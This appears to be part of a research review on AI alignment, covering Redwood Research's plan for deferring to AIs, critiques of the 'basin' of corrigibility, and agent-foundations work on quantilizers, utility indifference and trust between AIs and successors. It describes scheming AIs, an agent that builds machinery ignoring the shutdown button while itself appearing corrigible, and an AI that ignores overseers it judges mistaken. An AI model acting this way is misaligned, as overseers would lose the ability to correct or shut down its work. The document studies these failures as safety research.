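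This was a single run, and the leader was no more capable than the agents that made it. But the run suggests that a model's answers about what it would want in a successor may not predict what it will do with a real training job. A builder can also fail its principal through haste and low standards, even if it has no competing goal.

### Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AIs

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers how people might hand over nearly everything to AIs. The AIs would do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, make strategic decisions, and manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects and terrorists' use of AI.

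Humans would keep control over long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would have to stay corrigible to a chosen group of people or a human-run institution, and prevent later AIs from manipulating that group or institution. Redwood Research prefers this to building an AI that pursues good outcomes directly, because people could still change their minds.

Redwood Research thinks such a handover is probably the best option if there is very little time, but it would much rather have more time and calls the risks of a rushed handover huge. It recommends deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required, and probably no smarter than top human experts. Such AIs are less likely to be scheming (pretending to share human goals while planning to pursue their own), and people can check more of their work. Under the plan, however, up to hundreds of thousands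 of copies would work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, so people could not follow most of what they did.

The plan depends on early AIs making later handovers safer. If they are sufficiently trustworthy, competent and wise, they will work to improve these qualities in themselves and their successors. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference", because AIs that start inside it should become more trustworthy, as water in a basin runs to the bottom.

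Suppose the model in the medical example wants to give the company what the company wants, but wrongly believes that this is 20%, which is ten points off. If each generation finds and removes half of the remaining error, the first successor will be off by five points and the fifth by about 0.3. A model that simply prefers 20% has no reason to start correcting it.

Redwood Research guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month before outside dangers became urgent. This estimate doesn't include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 60%, the chance of starting well and then succeeding would be 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The plan also mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming. Redwood Research thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with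 months to spare.

To tell whether the AIs were ready, developers would have to judge how they behave on work that people can't check. They could test AIs in fields that people understand better than AI safety, or ask them to reproduce unpublished research. They could also deliberately weaken the supervision in training and measure how much worse the AIs behave on harder tasks. AIs might complete a project in weeks that would take people years, but people might then need months or years to review it. Redwood Research does not expect these tests to provide high assurance. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

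### The case against the basin

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that this kind of improvement will stop too early. Its author compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilders can fix every leak that appears on the lake, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers have no comparable theory.

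After an AI has run many research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does, it might no longer agree with habits that had always pleased its trainers, just as a person may reconsider a rule learned from their parents. Developers usually repair a fault by training the model on examples of it, but this may only teach the model to pass tests for that fault. The AI can't help much, because it too can only guess how such experiences will change it.

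In the medical example, suppose six of the ten points of error occur in the kinds of conversation the company tests, and the other four in kinds nobody has thought to test. If each generation halves only the error it can find, the measured error falls steadily towards zero and reaches 0.2 points after five generations, but the real error is still 4.2 points.

A commenter on the post asked why an AI could not notice such a change while it was happening and warn its developers. The author agreed this was possible but expected most such changes to be quick once the AI paid attention to them. The commenter replied that people often take years to break a habit they no longer endorse, or to lose their religion, and that AIs might also go through a long period in which they still wanted help.

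The post's author considers the approach almost certain to fail, having imagined many designs that would pass every available test and later go wrong. Such designs show that passing the tests is not enough, but not how often training would produce one. The author's more hopeful outcome is that engineers or AIs realise they can't find the remaining faults, and stop so that they can develop AI that people understand better. Redwood Research's plan also requires the AIs to keep checking how the handover is going and to bring people back if that seems better. The post and the plan therefore differ mainly over whether anyone would notice the problem in time.

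*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so even AIs that are not scheming will make errors that nobody detects. AIs that share weights, training processes and data will tend to make the same errors. Developers who mistake agreement among these AIs for independent evidence could then reach a catastrophically wrong conclusion about safety, even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose problems with objective benchmarks for their automated researchers. Developers who handed over strategy and the hardest safety research would have to do without such benchmarks.

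The humans may also be a weak point. Redwood Research warns that a company might ignore its AIs' advice to slow down. AIs with good judgement might also tell staff that the company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the AIs not to say so. The company would then be deferring to AIs that had learned to withhold such warnings.

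## What the common framing revealed and what it hid

If self-improvement, successor-building and human delegation are one problem, researchers can test a safeguard designed for one case in another. They have done this with two safeguards meant for AIs that people build, and both can disappear when such an AI builds another AI.

### Safeguards that last one generation

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a range of actions that people trust on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, describes an AI without this limit that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer might instead choose from the trades that cautious human traders make.

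If the scores are too high by c on average across the whole trusted range, and the agent keeps a fraction f of that range, Demski and Garrabrant's limit on the expected error is c/f. The error reaches this limit when all of it lies in the fraction that the agent keeps. If c is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and f is 0.1, the agent overestimates its chosen action by at most 0.1 on average. Reducing f to 0.01 gives the agent better-scoring actions but raises the limit to 1, which gives no protection because an error on this scale can't exceed 1 anyway.

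Now suppose a quantilizer has to design a successor. Its trusted range contains 100 equally likely designs that differ in how hard the successor will search, and harder search earns a better score. With f at 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the ten designs that search hardest and builds one of them. None of the ten has to be a quantilizer. The limit of 0.1 would still hold if c had included the errors of everything the successors might do. But people would then have to estimate in advance the errors of agents more capable than themselves, which they hoped the quantilizer would let them avoid.

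Even if a quantilizer had a reason to build only quantilizers, which Demski and Garrabrant doubt, the protection could gradually disappear. Suppose the successor also keeps the best tenth of its options but treats the first agent's behaviour as its trusted range. The best tenth of a best tenth is the best hundredth of the original range, so the limit on the error rises from 0.1 to 1. The successor therefore needs the original trusted range as well as the procedure. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski still describes this kind of limited search as a critical safety tool. He hopes that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, will help it tile.

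An AI can lose corrigibility in the same way. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues required that an agent stay corrigible when it modifies itself and that any new agents it creates also be corrigible, but they found that a proposal called utility indifference did not achieve this.

In the shutdown-button model, an agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility function for when somebody does. If it expects a lower score after a press, it has a reason to prevent one, and if it expects a higher score, it has a reason to cause one. Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same total either way. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one aim of this approach that the AI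 should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software to control the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop safely when the programmers press the button, but this would take a little extra effort. With invented figures, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Machinery ignores the button | Machinery obeys the button |
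|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction added after a press | 1,100 | 99 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 99 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because it expects 100 instead of 99 whether or not anyone presses it. A larger penalty for uncontrollable machinery would change nothing, since the correction would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any of its normal score to make the things it builds obey shutdown commands. The agent itself still shuts down when the programmers press the button, so programmers who tested only the agent would think the safeguard worked.

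Soares and colleagues reject the obvious repair, which is to penalise the agent for building anything without a shutdown button. The agent would still want what the penalty forbids, and would look for ways to get it that the penalty didn't cover. Designers also can't tell the agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then use much of its resources to keep checking that it could shut down. How much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors correctable was an open question in 2015. A version of indifference by Stuart Armstrong avoids the problem with the shutdown machinery, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

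This research has influenced work on trained systems. Thornley (2025) starts from theorems, one of them by Soares and colleagues, which show that under innocent-looking conditions an agent will nearly always have a preference about when it shuts down. He uses ideas from decision theory to design and train agents that can be shut down, an approach he calls constructive decision theory.

The question of self-modification leads Demski to recommend safeguards that an AI would choose to keep, even for an AI that nobody intends to let modify itself. He reasons that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance. His recommendation is good advice for human delegation, and developers would be less likely to think of it if they considered only the first system they built.

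### The successor's difficulty

Demski and Garrabrant also consider the problem from the successor's perspective. They imagine playing a game with a toddler and having to help the toddler while working out what the toddler wants. The toddler may be too irrational to seem to have a goal, or may have a goal that makes sense only within a mistaken picture of the world.

A highly capable AI might find some human goals confused, much as an adult finds some of a toddler's wishes confused. For example, a toddler might want the sun to stay up because it looks lonely when it goes to bed. An adult who wanted only to help could leave a lamp on, explain how the Earth turns, or say that the sun has friends, but wouldn't know which of these would fulfil the wish, because the wish depends on the sun being a person.

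The helper must be more capable than the toddler to be much use, but that also means the toddler can't supervise it well. Demski and Garrabrant find a related difficulty within a single agent that uses updateless decision theory, which must choose its responses before it learns its situation. Suppose the agent has three possible actions and might make any of ten observations. Once it has made an observation, it only has to compare the three actions, but to settle every response beforehand it has to compare 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. The earlier self has the much larger task, even though it knows less and may have less computing power.

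The toddler example applies better to human delegation than to self-improvement. An AI that changes itself can keep records of what it meant by its goals and how it applied them, and may remember having them. An adult can at least remember being a child, but an AI has never been human, so its human makers have to give it evidence of what they want through examples, instructions and corrections.

The example also shows why correction is still needed when an AI shares human intentions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the case of a toddler in a self-driving car to show when an AI could reasonably ignore an off switch. A capable AI might come to see all of its human overseers as it would see the toddler. If its judgement were as good as it believed, ignoring them might produce better results, but the overseers would have no way to tell this AI from one that was equally confident and wrong.

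### Why ideal agents got most of the attention

The common framing made it natural to start with the case that was easiest to formalize, an agent that knows its own goal and reasons about its future self. Studying this agent required no theory of how to discover human values, and researchers could hope that the results would later extend to people and AIs.

Demski now treats these cases more separately than the 2018 argument did. Demski and colleagues still use one framework for trust among AIs and trust between AIs and humans, but they list these as separate uses. They also use the framework to ask whether a theory of rational choice recommends that its own followers abandon it. They suggest that trust between humans and AIs is perhaps even more important than trust between AIs. Results about AIs trusting AIs can help preserve a safety property, but people must first decide which properties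 they want an AI to have.

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski describes a set of open problems about agents that have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. He says this set contains the clearest problems and the easiest new theorems, but he can imagine researchers solving all of them without learning much about how humans can trust AIs, because the results would mainly concern AIs whose values are completely fixed. This is the strongest evidence that the common name hides a difference, since Demski helped to introduce the name and still works on the problem.

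Some earlier results were even further from practice. Researchers described agents that hold probabilistic beliefs about agents like themselves, using reflective oracles, which are mathematical devices that let a program predict the output of any program, including itself. Such an agent can easily trust a successor because it can predict everything the successor will do, whereas human builders need a reason to trust successors whose actions they can't predict.

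Demski wants to bring the theory closer to human delegation by adding humans who are unsure of their own values. Existing models of an AI learning what a person wants usually assume that the person already knows. He also wants to allow for people and AIs that divide the world into different concepts. These additions cover most of what makes the toddler hard to help, so they are a large part of the problem of human delegation.

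Less effort went to the wrong case than it might seem. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists four papers under tiling agents and ten under agent foundations, the wider study of what agents are and how they reason. When Demski advertised for collaborators, he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. The choice mattered more within MIRI. In his post on Arbital, Christiano described stable self-improvement as seemingly a primary focus of MIRI's work.

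### What the word "successor" leaves open

The word "successor" suggests that one agent follows another, but not whether the first agent is still there afterwards. That matters a great deal if the first agent might be wrong about whether the successor will be good, but little if it has a sound proof.

Demski and colleagues define trust as having no wish to modify another agent, which partly avoids the ambiguity. They apply the definition to single moments of decision, which may belong to the same agent or to different ones, so it covers all three cases. But it describes an attitude towards a given set of possible modifications, and leaves open whether the trusting agent will get another chance to make modifications after seeing the results.

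A person who hires an accountant for a month and a person who permanently hands over a fortune might have equal trust in this sense, but only the first can learn from a mistake and act on it. Demski and colleagues touch on this difference when they discuss agents that learn. They expect that even realistic theorems will have to restrict self-modification somewhat, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is if it never finishes seeing the consequences. Builders who remain separate from their successor have the same problem if they hand over control permanently, but they can instead do so temporarily and compare the results with their original goals. Human delegation usually starts with that advantage, which a theory of single decisions does not represent.

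### More than two agents

Demski and Garrabrant mention organisations that try to keep their purpose over time, but their model has one initial agent and one successor. A company that trains an AI has competitors, managers who disagree, staff who can leave and customers with other interests. The model would need a way to combine these people's wishes before anyone could use it to work out what the successor should do.

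Andrew Critch has studied an AI that serves several people with different beliefs and values. As Demski explains, Critch's result establishes only that the outcome is Pareto-optimal, which means nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This is a weak requirement. Giving all of a shared $100 to one person satisfies it, because any other split would leave that person with less. Demski wants a theory that also includes fairness and ensures the outcome is not a catastrophe by anyone's values.

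When developers compete, the relation between one builder and its successor can matter less than it seems to. Christiano considered the worry that careful developers might need so much confidence in each change that competitors who let their systems' values drift would overtake them, though he expected human-level AI to help with this. Suppose a careful and a hasty developer are equally likely to build the first very powerful successor. The careful one has a 95% chance of giving it the right goals, and the hasty one has a 70% chance, so the overall chance is 82.5%. A theory that raised the careful developer's chance to 99% would raise the overall chance to 84.5%, whereas persuading the hasty developer to use the careful one's existing methods would raise it to 95%.

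If several powerful AIs have different values, even trustworthy successors could end up in destructive conflicts. Demski points to the folk theorems of game theory, which show that when cooperation can last, almost any other stable pattern of behaviour usually can too, including patterns in which nobody gets what they want. A proof that each AI faithfully serves its maker would not show which pattern the AIs would settle into.

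The two-agent model also omits the case of an AI that builds a successor for someone else. Trust, as Demski and colleagues define it, does not always pass along a chain, so people may trust an AI that trusts its successor without trusting the successor themselves. In the construction example, programmers who had tested only the agent's own shutdown behaviour might see no reason to modify the agent. The agent would not want to modify the software that ignores the button, but the programmers would want to change it as soon as they understood it.

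Demski and colleagues could answer that they want later AIs to preserve properties such as not harming people, so human interests are already part of AI-to-AI trust. That answer is fair if the designers have identified the right properties and the first AI has them. The chain of trust fails when people have tested only the first AI's own behavior and not what it will accept in an AI it builds.

### What defenders and critics have said since

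Demski and Garrabrant anticipated the complaint that their theory did not resemble real AI. They wrote that they were treating their questions as "an *intellectual puzzle*, and not as an *instrumental strategy*", and compared the difference to the one between science and engineering. They worried that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful AIs while still confused about what an agent is. They did not expect future AIs to run on formal logic, or to fail because nobody had solved a particular puzzle about trust.

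This is a reasonable defence against critics who expect every theorem to repair a fault in a language model, but a less convincing reason to put this research ahead of other work. Demski and Garrabrant say they hope the answers will eventually make alignment more manageable, and that curiosity is not their ultimate reason for choosing these questions. Critics can therefore fairly ask how much the answers have helped, and whether researchers could have learned more by studying human delegation directly.

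Some critics doubt that a theory can help with language models if it would look the same whatever kind of AI had come first. Others want experiments to test whether its concepts match anything real. Defenders reply that generality is an advantage, because the danger they worry about comes from highly capable agents of any kind. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a general theory could help whoever builds the most capable systems, but only if it is ready by then.

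*Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* uses the framing more modestly, as a list of ways in which a real system does or does not resemble Emmy. Language models have clear inputs and outputs within a conversation, but they also affect users, politics and the supply of computing power. The post finds them least like embedded agents in reasoning about themselves and improving themselves. Fan and colleagues' model edited a copy of its own weights, which shows that how well a model fits this part of the description depends heavily on the tools people give it. The framing drew attention to self-modification well before language models could modify themselves.

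Opinions around MIRI are also mixed, and the favourable ones tend to be about the past. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee gave a personal view that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. A comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, says MIRI's earlier plan "failed gracefully" because it started by trying to understand agents instead of spending heavily on systems that nobody understood. This counts in favour of the plan's safety, but if the theory came too late, other developers could still build such systems without it.

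Demski has changed his method more than his aim. In a reply on *seeking collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious solutions. He would now rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove each action safe. But he did not accept the commenter's suggestion of keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed. He argued that if researchers don't understand what the algorithm learns, they can't rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement.

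Demski's later work also relaxes some of the earlier idealisations. According to *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026), his first paper on trust treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always worked as expected. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking, which better fits an agent that is part of the world. In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), he argues from what he calls a love of knowledge, but says allowing agents to change their basic concepts seems important for describing trust between humans and AIs.

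Abram Demski keeps the original order of work, according to his MATS page for people who want to work with him. He starts with an agent trusting itself, which he describes as simpler but already difficult, and aims to clarify how humans can justifiably trust AI. He hopes this will eventually produce advice for engineers who work on language models. Meanwhile, he is trying to guess what the advice might be so that researchers can test some of it sooner.

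Another page with the same title, MATS's *Abram Demski*, describes a project that starts closer to human delegation. It uses two logical inductors, which are mathematical models of reasoners that improve their beliefs as they compute. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. The goal is to determine when one should trust the other. The project keeps the general idea of trust from 2018 but gives people and AI separate ways of learning from the outset, instead of treating the human case as an extension of an agent trusting itself.
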